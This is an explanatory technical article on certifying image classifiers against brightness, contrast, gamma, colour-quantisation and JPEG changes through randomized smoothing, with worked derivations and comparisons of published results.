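# Certified robustness of image classifiers to brightness, contrast, gamma and colour quantisation

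## Brightness, gamma and compression, and what a certificate promises

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture a label such as "frog" or "stop sign". Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove that a given picture's label stays the same under a stated kind of change. Much of that work concerns noise, meaning small, arbitrary changes to individual pixels. Everyday handling changes pictures in other ways, such as when someone brightens a photograph, a camera applies gamma correction, or a program saves an image with fewer colours or as a JPEG file. Such a change affects nearly every pixel at once, but one or two numbers usually describe it completely.

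### The changes, one pixel at a time

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers between 0 (no light) and 1 (full intensity). A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 3,072 in all. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528. The table shows how four changes affect a dark value of 0.2 and a light one of 0.8.

| Change | Formula | Setting | 0.2 becomes | 0.8 becomes |
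|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | x + b | b = 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.900 |
| Contrast | e^k · x | k = 0.2 (factor 1.22) | 0.244 | 0.977 |
| Gamma correction | x^γ | γ = 2 | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| Rounding to n bits | round((2^n − 1)·x) / (2^n − 1) | n = 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The transformation parameter (b, k or γ) sets the strength of a change. Brightness shifts dark and light values by the same amount. Contrast shifts light values more than dark ones, and its factor is written as e^k so that it is always positive. Gamma correction leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and adjusts the values between them nonlinearly. Muravev and Petiushko (2021) note in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* that gamma correction looks like a change of brightness to the human eye.

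Rounding depends on the bit depth n, the number of bits per colour channel. It keeps 2^n levels with 2^n − 1 steps between them, which gives four levels in the table and 256 in an ordinary 8-bit file. Unlike the other three formulas, rounding has no inverse. With four levels, 0.2 and 0.4 both round to 0.333, so the original value cannot be recovered.

JPEG compression cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrites each block as 64 frequency coefficients, divides each coefficient by the matching entry in a table and rounds the result to a whole number. A quality setting from 0 to 100 determines the table, and a lower setting means coarser rounding.

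Papers use "brightness" and "contrast" for different operations, so their percentages can't be compared directly without checking the definitions. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) uses the definitions above and combines them as e^k(x + b), adding the shift before multiplying by the factor. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026), "brightness" is a multiplication, and "contrast" is a multiplication plus a shift. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) also treats brightness as a factor. For the dark pixel of 0.2 used earlier, adding 0.4 gives 0.6, while multiplying by 1.4 gives 0.28, and an author could reasonably call either change "brightness +40%".

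### What they do to ordinary classifiers

*Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) classes brightness, contrast and colour changes as photometric, meaning that they alter intensities but not spatial structure, and imitate differences in lighting, sensors and surroundings. People also cause such changes when they process images. Gamma correction is a standard tool in image enhancement and medical imaging, and websites compress pictures to save bandwidth. In *Picking Up Quantization Steps for Compressed Image Classification*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2023) say that even taking a screenshot and saving it can compress a picture. They show three ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, labels correctly before JPEG compression but quite differently after compression at quality 75, the default in a common Python imaging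 library. Because these three examples were selected, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

An attacker can also choose the parameter deliberately. Li and colleagues measured the damage this does to undefended networks, which were trained only for accuracy on clean data. They used 500 test images from each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes, here at 224 by 224 pixels).

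| Data | Change allowed | Clean accuracy | Random attack | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | brightness ±50% | 98.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | brightness ±40% | 88.6% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| ImageNet | brightness ±40% | 74.4% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| MNIST | brightness and contrast ±50% | 98.6% | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | brightness and contrast ±40% | 88.6% | 21.0% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet | brightness and contrast ±40% | 74.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

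The random attack draws parameters at random from the allowed range, while the adaptive attacks use the network's output to guide the search. With brightness alone, the random attack does almost as much damage as a guided search, presumably because there is only one parameter to search over. (*TSS* gives 21.8% for the random brightness attack on ImageNet in its text but 19.6% in its table; the difference does not affect this comparison.) On CIFAR-10 with two parameters, the adaptive attacks leave less than half the accuracy that the random attack does. The allowed range is wide. A brightness shift of 0.4 takes a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, which makes the picture washed-out or nearly black.

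Newer models hold up much better, at least on average. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open-weight vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, under 133 corruption settings, including changes to brightness, contrast, gamma, bit depth and JPEG quality. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of visual perception and reasoning, cutting brightness to a tenth lowered the scores of nine of the models by 1.6 percentage points on average. A separate table lists a loss of 3.99 points for the Qwen3-VL family, which is hard to reconcile with that mean but still modest. JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered the same family's score by 0.31 points and the InternVL3.5 family's by 0.63. A plausible reason for such resilience, given in *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), is that the enormous training sets already contain many of the common corruptions.

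Average accuracy hides some of the newly wrong answers, though, because newly right ones cancel them out. Saxena and colleagues also counted the newly wrong answers separately, which is more informative for anyone who cares about a particular picture. Darkening images to a tenth of their brightness turned between 2.5% and 6.6% of the questions from right to wrong, depending on the model, and JPEG compression at quality 20 did so for between 0.8% and 4.3%.

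Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO v2 families, which turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use. Nine common edits, including JPEG compression and changes to brightness and contrast, shifted the embeddings enough for Liu and colleagues to call the models "generally non-robust", and classifiers built on the embeddings lost accuracy. The drop they highlight, 9.4% for an ImageNet classifier, comes from a blur, so it is weak evidence about brightness. *SNAP* (2025) tested classifiers on photographs taken at different exposures, which is closer to real use. All of them did worse on over-exposed and under-exposed photographs, especially the under-exposed ones.

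A guided search for bad lighting does far more harm than these fixed settings. In *When Lighting Deceives* (2025), the vision-language model LLaVA-1.6 scored 72.10 on clean images, 69.19 under randomly chosen lighting and 61.60 under the worst lighting the attack found. For another model, OpenFlamingo, the three scores were 70.20, 66.37 and 53.93. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) reports that a patch of light tuned by a genetic algorithm cut the accuracy of one CLIP model by 82 points, to 11%. Light that varies across the scene can change an image in more ways than a uniform shift x + b, so these figures do not transfer directly to plain brightness changes. It is unclear how much harm a guided search over plain brightness would do to a current model.

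### Tested, probable and proved

All of these numbers come from testing, which shows only that a classifier keeps its answer at the settings tried, although people tend to conclude more from it. Muravev and Petiushko tested gamma by moving γ away from 1 in steps of 0.01 (0.1 in some of the slower cases) until the classifier got the label wrong. They still warn that a range found this way can be over-optimistic, since the label may change and change back between two steps. Liu and colleagues used five equally spaced settings per edit, which is enough to estimate drift but not to support a guarantee.

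A different claim is that the classifier keeps its answer for, say, 99.5% of brightness shifts drawn at random between −0.4 and 0.4. That may be enough when lamps, weather or careless editing set the shift, but it gives little assurance against an attacker who is free to choose b. The remaining 0.5% could be one interval of width 0.004. A hundred random trials would miss it entirely with probability 0.995^100, about 61%, while an attacker needs to find it only once. Li and colleagues make this point about earlier work, which on ImageNet could offer guarantees only against certain random attacks. Their comparison lists DistSPT at 16% for rotations of up to 30 degrees, with that reservation beside the number.

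The strongest claim is that the classifier's answer stays the same for every parameter value in a range, including untested values, and this requires a proof. A certificate is the set of changes for which such a proof holds on a given image. For example, an image might be certified to keep the label "frog" for all b from −0.2 to 0.2. Computing a certificate does not require knowing the true label, so a wrong answer can be certified just as a right one can. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose certificate covers the whole stated range of changes.

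The methods of Li and colleagues and of Muravev and Petiushko certify a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that the trained network, the base classifier f, gives most often when the image is randomly changed. Both methods estimate those frequencies from samples, so a certificate can be wrong with a small probability α, which both papers set at 0.1%.

On ImageNet, with brightness changes within ±40%, the smoothed classifier of Li and colleagues kept 70.4% accuracy under both random and adaptive attacks, and they could prove 70.0%. The difference is two of the 500 test pictures, which neither attack broke and no proof covers. This is much smaller than the sampling error from choosing 500 pictures, which is roughly four points either way. The gap was wider when the same team shifted ImageNet pictures sideways or vertically by up to 100 pixels. The classifier then kept 69.2% accuracy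 under attack, and the team could prove 50.0%.

A certificate also covers only the changes its formula describes. For example, a certificate for the brightness shift x + b, which adds the same b to every pixel, does not cover a lamp that darkens the left half of a scene.

### Why guarantees against pixel noise fall short

Certificates against pixel noise came earlier, and one could try reusing them for brightness. They usually guarantee that the label stays the same for every image within a certain radius of the original, measured in ℓ2 distance. The ℓ2 distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared differences between their values. A brightness shift of b changes each of an image's d values by b, so the distance is √(d·b²), or |b|·√d. A shift of 0.1 therefore moves a 32 by 32 colour image by 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5, and a 224 by 224 one by 0.1 × √150,528 = 38.8.

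Certified radii are much smaller. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. The radius in *TSS* is then

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the leading label under the noise, p_B an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Take σ = 0.25, the value that Muravev and Petiushko found to work best when they added pixel noise to their own method, and a very confident classifier with p_A = 0.999 and p_B = 0.001. The radius comes to 0.77. On the small image that covers a brightness shift of 0.014, or three and a half steps of an 8-bit file. On the large image it covers 0.002, about half a step, which is less than the file can record.

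More noise gives a larger radius but degrades the image. At the same confidence, a radius of 5.5 would require σ = 1.8 and a radius of 38.8 would require σ = 12.6, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. No classifier recognises anything through that much noise. Higher resolution makes the problem worse, because the distance grows with √d while the formula for R does not contain d.

A ball of radius 38.8 around the original image contains far too many other pictures. Since 38.8 squared is about 1,505, the ball includes every picture in which about 500 pixels have changed from black to white, enough to fill a 22 by 22 patch anywhere on a dark background. A guarantee for the whole ball has to cover all of those pictures too. The brightened versions of an image, however, lie on a straight line through the 150,528-dimensional space of images, with one point for each b. Methods for brightness, contrast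 and gamma exploit this by randomising the parameter instead of the individual pixels, so the certificate is directly a range of b, k or γ. Whether that works depends on what happens when a random brightening is applied to an already brightened picture.

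## How the changes combine: sums, products, rounding and clipping

The smoothed classifier g applies random changes to copies of the picture it receives. If an attacker has already brightened that picture, each copy has both the attacker's change and the defender's random change.

Brightness changes are easy to handle because they add. Suppose the attacker adds 0.1 to every pixel value of an image x, and the defender then adds a random number b drawn from a distribution centred on 0. The base classifier receives x + 0.1 + b, which is what it would receive without the attack if the defender had drawn 0.1 + b. The attack therefore only shifts the centre of the distribution from 0 to 0.1, and a proof only has to compare two distributions of a single number, however large the image or the network.

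This works because the attacker's change followed by the defender's is equivalent to a single change that the defender could make to the original picture. Where this equivalence fails, the copies of the attacked picture may be ones that the defender could never produce from the original. The answers of f on the original's copies then give no information about its answers on the attacked picture's copies.

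### Two definitions

Write φ(x, s) for the picture x after a change with parameter s. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if for every s there is a function r_s, acting on parameters alone, such that

φ(φ(x, s), t) = φ(x, r_s(t))

for every picture x and every parameter t. Here s is the attacker's choice and t the defender's random draw. The function r_s may not depend on the picture. It must also be injective (different values of t give different results) and continuously differentiable, with a Jacobian that never vanishes, which for a single parameter means a slope that is never zero. These conditions are there because the proof works with the probability density of r_s(t). If r_s sent a whole interval of draws to one value, that value would have a positive probability and no ordinary density. A transformation is additive if r_s(t) = s + t.

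Muravev and Petiushko define a multiplicatively composable transformation ψ by the rule

ψ_δ(ψ_θ(x)) = ψ_{δ·θ}(x),

again for all pictures and parameters. If there are several parameters, each multiplies its counterpart. The value that leaves a picture unchanged is 1, whereas for an additive transformation it is 0, so the defender needs a distribution over positive numbers that concentrates around 1. For positive factors this is a special case of the resolvable transformation, with r_s(t) = s·t.

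Rotation is not resolvable, because turning a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30 degrees once. The turned pixels do not land on the grid, so the program has to interpolate each time. Gaussian blur is resolvable with the squared radius as its parameter, since blurring with squared radius 4 and then 5 equals one blur with squared radius 9. No Gaussian blur undoes another, so a resolvable transformation need not have an inverse.

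### Sums and products

Brightness is additive, since (x + b₁) + b₂ = x + (b₁ + b₂).

Applying two gamma corrections in sequence multiplies their exponents, since (x^γ)^β = x^(γβ). If the attacker applies γ = 2 to a pixel of 0.2, it becomes 0.04. If the defender then draws β = 1.5 and applies it, the pixel becomes 0.008, which is 0.2 cubed.

Contrast changes combine by multiplying their factors or, equivalently, by adding their log-contrasts k, because e^(k₂)·e^(k₁)·x = e^(k₁+k₂)·x. Applying a factor of 1.22 (k = 0.2) twice gives a factor of 1.49 (k = 0.4).

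Contrast and brightness together are less tidy. With the combined change e^k(x + b) that Li and colleagues use, two applications give

e^(k₂)(e^(k₁)(x + b₁) + b₂) = e^(k₁+k₂)(x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)·b₂).

Applying one contrast and brightness change (k₁, b₁) and then another (k₂, b₂) is equivalent to a single change with log-contrast k₁ + k₂ and brightness b₁ + e^(−k₁)·b₂. The pair is therefore resolvable, but it is not additive because the first contrast change rescales the second brightness shift. For example, with a pixel value of 0.2, a contrast factor of 2 and a brightness shift of 0.1, doubling first gives 0.4 and then 0.5, the same result as shifting by 0.05 before doubling. Shifting by 0.1 first gives 0.3 and then 0.6.

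An attack on contrast therefore changes how widely the defender's random brightness varies. If the attacker doubles the contrast, the defender's brightness noise has half its usual spread relative to the original picture. A normal distribution stays normal under this rescaling, but when Li and colleagues applied their general rule directly, they got expressions they could not solve, so they used an intermediate distribution.

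The order of contrast and brightness in the formula also matters. If contrast comes first, as in e^k·x + b, two applications give a total shift of e^(k₂)·b₁ + b₂, so the defender's random contrast now rescales the attacker's shift. Both versions describe the same family of pictures, but the same b has a different effect in each. At a contrast factor of 1.4, b = 0.4 adds 0.56 to the final value in e^k(x + b) and 0.4 in e^k·x + b. Li and colleagues use e^k(x + b) in their theory, but the key to their results gives (1 + c)x + b, so their figures for combined changes need some care to interpret.

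Brightness shifts and gamma correction are each resolvable, but a brightness shift followed by gamma correction, (x + b)^γ, is not. Applying it twice can give a result that no single change of the same form matches. For example, applying it with b = 0 and γ = 2, then with b = 0.1 and γ = 2, gives (x² + 0.1)². A single change would need b = 0.1 and γ = 2 to match this at x = 0 and x = 1, but at x = 0.5 it gives 0.36 instead of 0.1225.

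### A logarithm turns products into sums

Most results on smoothing concern random numbers that add up. A factor can use them after a change of scale. If a = log γ and b = log β, then

γ·β = e^a · e^b = e^(a+b),

so multiplying two gamma factors is the same as adding their logarithms. The defender can draw a from a normal distribution around 0, apply gamma correction with the factor e^a, obtain a range for a from the additive theory and convert its ends back. Muravev and Petiushko credit this route to Fischer, Baader and Vechev's *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). Writing the contrast factor as e^k has the same purpose.

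The logarithm applies only to the parameter, not to the image, but it changes which factors count as equally far from "no change". On the logarithmic scale, γ = 0.5 and γ = 2 are both 0.693 away from zero, so a certificate that is symmetric on this scale and covers one also covers the other. The range from 0.5 to 1.5 is symmetric around 1, but its logarithms run from −0.693 to 0.405. Muravev and Petiushko argue that symmetry on the logarithmic scale is not always desirable, and they also smooth over the factor directly, with an asymmetric distribution.

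### Rounding merges levels

So far the pixel values have been exact real numbers. An ordinary image file stores them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving a changed image rounds them.

Rounding is idempotent, so repeating it at the same bit depth changes nothing, but it has no inverse, which causes problems when it follows gamma correction. With γ = 2, level L becomes L²/255 before rounding. Level 11 gives 121/255 = 0.47, which rounds to 0, and level 12 gives 0.56, which rounds to 1. Levels 0 to 11 therefore all become 0, and the 256 original levels map to only 192 distinct ones. A defender who then draws γ = 0.5 would exactly undo the first change if there were no rounding. Because of the rounding, a pixel that started at level 11 stays at 0, and one that started at level 20 comes back as 22.6 before it is rounded again.

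Brightening by gamma merges levels near white. With γ = 0.5, levels 253 and 254 both become 254. Near black it spreads levels apart, sending level 1 to level 16, so a small rounding error from the attacker's step can become a large one when the defender then brightens the image.

Muravev and Petiushko call the difference between the two successive changes and the single change they should equal the conversion error:

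ε(β, γ, x) = G_β(G_γ(x)) − G_(βγ)(x),

where G_γ is gamma correction with factor γ. Without rounding it is zero for every picture. With 8 bits per channel they found it usually too large to ignore.

Changing brightness alone avoids this problem if the original pixels are whole levels. A shift of 0.15 is 38.25 levels, and after rounding every pixel has gone up by exactly 38. The saved picture is the original brightened by b = 0.149 instead of 0.15, and the sum rule still holds. Contrast changes do have the problem, because the fractional part differs from pixel to pixel. After an increase in contrast, rounding moves each value by up to half a level. Halving the contrast also merges neighbouring levels.

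### Bit depth and JPEG quality as parameters

A defender cannot smooth over bit depth or JPEG quality by adding normal noise to them, because neither is continuous. Ordinary images offer only eight bit depths, and JPEG quality is a whole number from 0 to 100.

Having few values would not be fatal if they combined properly. Li and colleagues smooth over sideways shifts, which also come in whole pixels, by drawing a real number and rounding it. If the attacker has moved the picture by 7 pixels and the defender draws 2.3, the picture moves by 9 in total, which is also 7 + 2.3 rounded. (They call this additive without restriction. Strictly it needs a whole-number attack: two shifts of 0.4 move nothing, while one of 0.8 moves the picture by a pixel. No attacker gains from that, since a shift of 0.4 leaves the picture where it was.)

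Bit depths do not combine like this. Rounding 0.2 to two bits gives 0.333, and rounding that to three bits gives 0.286, whereas rounding 0.2 directly to three bits gives 0.143. No single bit depth gives the same result as these two steps for every pixel value. For depths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 bits, every level of a coarser depth is also a level of the finer ones, and the coarser rounding determines the result in either order. However, once an attacker has reduced a picture to two bits, the defender gets the same picture whether the random draw is 2, 4 or 8, which violates the injectivity condition.

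The same problem arises with JPEG's frequency coefficients, where rounding twice can give a different result from applying only the second rounding. Rounding a coefficient of 10 to the nearest multiple of 7 gives 7, and rounding that to the nearest multiple of 3 gives 6, but rounding 10 directly to the nearest multiple of 3 gives 9.

Reducing the colour depth of every incoming picture can wipe out small manipulations, but it did not withstand an attack designed for it in tests by Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020). *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* treats colour-depth reduction, compression and random noise as lossy channels in front of the network. All of them recovered similar accuracy against attackers who did not know about the defence. Against an attack built for the defence in use, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.70% with colour-depth reduction and 51.50%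 with Gaussian noise. This suggests that fixed rounding is a poor substitute for a random change, although noise without a proof is no guarantee either, since a longer attack could reduce accuracy to zero. These attacks altered individual pixels, so the results provide little evidence about brightness changes.

### Clipping loses much more

An image file cannot hold a pixel value above 1 or below 0. If an attacker raises a pixel of 0.9 by 0.3, the sum is 1.2, which is clipped to 1.0 when the file is stored. If the defender then lowers the pixel by 0.3, the result is 0.7 instead of the original 0.9.

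Like rounding, clipping is idempotent and has no inverse, but its errors can be much larger. The error in this example is 0.2, or 51 levels. A brightness shift of 0.4, the edge of the range that Li and colleagues certify on ImageNet, merges the 103 levels from 153 to 255 into one. On a 32 by 32 colour image, an error of 0.2 in a tenth of the values gives an ℓ2 distance of 3.5, whereas the earlier certificate against pixel noise, for a very confident classifier and σ = 0.25, reached only 0.77. Extra pixel noise may absorb rounding errors, but it is unlikely to absorb clipping errors this large.

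Gamma correction never clips, because it maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself. Muravev and Petiushko say this is why they can certify gamma for stored images relatively easily. Lowering the contrast factor does not clip either, but raising it to 1.4 clips every value above 0.714.

Li and colleagues certify brightness and contrast changes without clipping the results to the range from 0 to 1, so the 70.0% they prove on ImageNet applies to images whose pixel values can be as high as 1.4 or as low as −0.4. Semantify-NN, an earlier certification method, includes clipping. On MNIST, Li and colleagues compare their 97.6%, for contrast and brightness changes within ±50%, with at most 74% for Semantify-NN with a much narrower contrast range. They acknowledge that the difference in clipping makes a one-to-one comparison difficult.

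They also sketch a remedy that treats the lower and upper clipping limits as two more parameters and applies the same theory. This does not appear to work as it stands, because the rule for combining the limits is not injective, as the definition of a resolvable transformation requires. Clipping at 0.8 and then at 0.9 gives the same picture as clipping at 0.8 and then at 1.0, since only the lower ceiling has any effect. After an attacker has clipped at 0.8, every random ceiling above 0.8 is therefore equivalent to a ceiling of exactly 0.8 on the original picture, and a ceiling drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of taking that value.

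### Where the rounding and clipping happen

Rounding and clipping do not invalidate the certificate if the attacker's image reaches the defender with its values intact and both operations happen only after the defender adds the random shift. They then count as the first layer of the base classifier f, which the proof allows to be any function that returns a label. In the example above, the pixel goes from 0.9 to 1.2 and back to 0.9 before anything clips it, so clipping leaves it unchanged.

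Rounding or clipping causes trouble when it happens between the attacker's change and the defender's, as it normally does because most pictures reach a classifier as files. Muravev and Petiushko call the setting without rounding or clipping losses "idealized" and the one with ordinary 8-bit storage "realistic", and note that other work usually assumes the former. The idealised setting fits an attacker who can give the program an array of high-precision numbers, but not one who uploads a JPEG or changes the lamp in front of a camera, since the camera also rounds and clips the image before the classifier receives it.

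An idealised certificate for brightness still covers some stored pictures. If the original has no value below 0.1 or above 0.9, a shift b of up to 0.1 in either direction clips nothing, and rounding a shifted 8-bit picture only changes b slightly. But if the original has even one pure white pixel, the certificate doesn't cover any brightening, and photographs with a bright sky or a lamp often have many such pixels.

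Losing the inverse also matters for a defender who never sees the original and must certify changes to the received picture instead. If the attacker added 0.1 and nothing clipped, subtracting 0.1 recovers the original, so a certificate that covers −0.1 proves that the original would have received the same label. After clipping or merging, there may be no brightness or gamma setting that recovers the original. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by certifying changes to the original picture, which suits a benchmark because the original is available.

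| Change | Two in a row | Inverse | What a proof needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, x + b | b₁ + b₂ | −b | Random b; no clipping before the defender's step |
| Contrast, e^k·x | k₁ + k₂ (factors multiply) | −k | Random k; no clipping, and an allowance for rounding in stored images |
| Contrast with brightness, e^k(x + b) | k₁ + k₂ and b₁ + e^(−k₁)·b₂ | −k and −e^k·b | Random k and b, with a correction for the rescaled brightness; the same conditions on storage |
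| Gamma, x^γ | γ₁·γ₂ (logarithms add) | 1/γ | Random γ or log γ; an allowance for rounding in stored images |
| Rounding to n bits | Same depth: no further change; different depths: no general rule | None | A separate check of each bit depth |
| JPEG at quality q | No general rule | None | A separate check of each setting, or a bound on how far the pixels move |
| Clipping to 0–1 | No further change | None | A place inside f, or pixels that never reach the limits |

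## Smoothing over brightness: the basic proof

Two brightness shifts in a row equal one shift by their sum, so a defender can randomise the shift instead of the individual pixels. To classify a picture x, the defender draws many numbers t from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, adds each t to every pixel value in a separate copy of x, runs the base classifier f on the copies and returns the most frequent label. This procedure is the smoothed classifier g. With σ = 0.3, if f labels 900 of 1,000 copies "frog" and the other 100 "toad", g returns "frog".

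These vote shares come from a sample, so a real certificate uses confidence bounds instead of raw counts. The proof takes as given that f returns the leading label with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B.

Smoothing began with noise added to individual pixels. *GSmooth* (2022) traces the method to Lecuyer and colleagues (2019), who took it from differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to protect the records in a dataset. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then improved the bound and applied it to realistic images in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Li and colleagues say their theorem generalises that result.

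The vote protects against narrow ranges of wrong answers that random testing misses. Suppose f mislabels the picture for every shift between 0.200 and 0.204 but for no other shift nearby. An attacker who finds this range can fool f. With σ = 0.3, however, at most 0.53% of the draws fall in that range, wherever the attacker moves the centre of the draws, so the other copies outvote the mislabelled ones. Wide ranges of wrong answers can still change the result, so the proof has to show how far the attacker can move the centre before that could happen.

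### The general theorem

Let P₀ be the distribution of the defender's random parameter and P₁ the distribution of the total change after the attack. For brightness, P₀ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and P₁ is the same distribution centred on the attacker's shift b. Let Λ(t) be the density of P₁ at t divided by the density of P₀ at t. With σ = 0.3 and b = 0.3, Λ is 0.22 at t = −0.3 and 1.65 at t = 0.3, so the attack makes a total shift of −0.3 much rarer and one of 0.3 more common.

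The theorem needs a function ξ(p). Collect parameter values in order of increasing Λ, starting with those that the attack makes rarest, until the collection has probability p under P₀. Its probability under P₁ is ξ(p). In symbols,

τ_p = inf{c ≥ 0 : P₀(Λ ≤ c) ≥ p},

ξ(p) = sup{P₁(S) : {Λ < τ_p} ⊆ S ⊆ {Λ ≤ τ_p} and P₀(S) ≤ p}.

Li and colleagues prove that if

ξ(p_A) + ξ(1 − p_B) > 1,

then the label that leads the vote under P₀ also leads it under P₁. Here ξ(p_A) is the smallest share that the leading label can have after the attack, and 1 − ξ(1 − p_B) is the largest share that any other label can reach. The condition requires the smallest share to exceed the largest.

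(Their statement of the theorem omits the condition P₀(S) ≤ p, although their proof uses it. For normal noise it makes no difference. With uniform or exponential noise, many parameter values have the same Λ, and without the condition the theorem would certify shifts that can change the label.)

So far both votes concern the same picture x, whereas a real attacker hands the defender a different picture. A corollary closes this gap for resolvable transformations, those for which two changes in a row, s and then t, equal a single change r_s(t). For every label y,

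P[f(φ(φ(x, s), t)) = y] = P[f(φ(x, r_s(t))) = y].

The left side is the share of votes for y on the attacked picture. The right side is y's share on the original picture when the defender's parameter follows the distribution of r_s(t) instead of P₀. If the theorem's condition holds with that distribution as P₁, then g(φ(x, s)) = g(x), so the attack does not change the answer. For brightness, r_b(t) = b + t, so P₁ is the normal distribution centred on b.

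The equality must hold exactly, so the proof assumes that nothing clips or rounds the pixel values between the attacker's change and the defender's. *GSmooth* makes the broader criticism that such methods work only for simple transformations that are resolvable.

The proof assumes only that f assigns labels to pictures, so it applies to networks of any size and design. Researchers still reuse the proof for very different classifiers. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies randomised smoothing to models that first detect concepts in a picture and then derive a label from them. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) treats the check for a watermark as a classifier with two labels and borrows the certificates from image classification.

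### The classifier that an attack hurts most

The defender knows how often f returned "frog" but not how f would label every possible shift. The proof therefore uses the worst case among all classifiers with the same p_A, which is the one where "frog" loses the most votes when the attacker moves the centre. If "frog" still wins the vote for that classifier, it also wins for f.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, identifies this worst case. The worst classifier returns "frog" for the shifts with the smallest Λ, which are those that the attack makes rarest, until it fills its quota of "frog" answers. It returns something else for the rest.

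To see why no other classifier is worse, let S be the set of lowest-ratio shifts with probability p_A under P₀, and let τ be the highest ratio in S. Suppose another classifier answers "frog" on a set A that is at least as probable as S under P₀. Changing S into A removes shifts with ratios of at most τ and adds shifts with ratios of at least τ. If the removed shifts have probability m under P₀, they have probability at most τ·m under P₁. The added shifts have probability at least m under P₀, so they have probability at least τ·m under P₁. "Frog" therefore keeps at least as many votes with A as with S.

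The runner-up works the other way round. Its share grows most if it occupies the shifts with the highest ratios.

### From the vote to a range of brightness

For normal noise and an attack b > 0, the ratio is

Λ(t) = exp(b·t/σ² − b²/(2σ²)),

which rises with t. The lowest ratios therefore belong to the lowest shifts, and the worst classifier returns the leading label whenever t is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Moving the centre of the draws up by b reduces the probability of falling below this cut-off from p_A to

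Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − b/σ).

A runner-up that occupies the highest shifts rises from p_B to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + b/σ).

The leading label stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − b/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + b/σ. Solving for b, and using symmetry for negative shifts, gives the brightness certificate:

|b| < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.3, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two normal values are 1.2816 and −1.2816, and the limit is 0.384. At a shift of 0.1, "frog" is guaranteed at least 83% of the vote. The guaranteed share falls to 73% at 0.2, 61% at 0.3 and 50% at 0.384.

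No formula that uses only p_A and p_B can certify a larger shift, because some classifiers with these vote shares fail just beyond 0.384. One example is a network that answers "frog" until the picture is 0.384 brighter than the original and "toad" for anything brighter. Its smoothed version changes its answer when the picture is brightened by more than 0.384. Real networks are more likely to fail both when a picture is too bright and when it is too dark. If f returned "frog" only for shifts between −0.493 and 0.493, p_A would again be 0.9. The smoothed classifier would then keep its answer for shifts up to about 0.49, but the certificate would still stop at 0.384.

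A common simplification sets p_B = 1 − p_A, as if all the remaining votes went to one rival. The limit then becomes σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). This gives the same limit as the full formula when there is only one rival, but it can miss a valid certificate when the remaining votes are split among several classes. With σ = 0.3, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.10, the full formula certifies shifts up to 0.173 and the simplified one certifies nothing.

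The right-hand side is the same as in the certificate against pixel noise, but it now limits b directly instead of the ℓ2 distance between two images. The radius of 0.77 from the earlier pixel-noise example therefore becomes a brightness shift of 0.77. On a 224 by 224 colour image, that is 388 times the shift the pixel-noise certificate could cover.

### Which noise to draw

The theorem works for any noise that has a density. Li and colleagues derived the limit for five distributions. The table gives their formulas for a standard deviation of 1 and p_B = 1 − p_A, with the values at two levels of confidence. Its last column shows the p_A needed to certify a shift of one standard deviation.

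| Noise | Shifts covered | Limit | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A for a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Both directions | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | 1.28 | 3.09 | 0.84 |
| Laplace | Both directions | −log(2 − 2p_A)/√2 | 1.14 | 4.39 | 0.88 |
| Uniform | Both directions | 2√3·(p_A − 1/2) | 1.39 | 1.73 | 0.79 |
| Exponential | Positive only | −log(2 − 2p_A) | 1.61 | 6.21 | 0.82 |
| Folded normal | Positive only | 1.66·(Φ⁻¹((1 + p_A)/2) − 0.674) | 1.61 | 4.34 | 0.80 |

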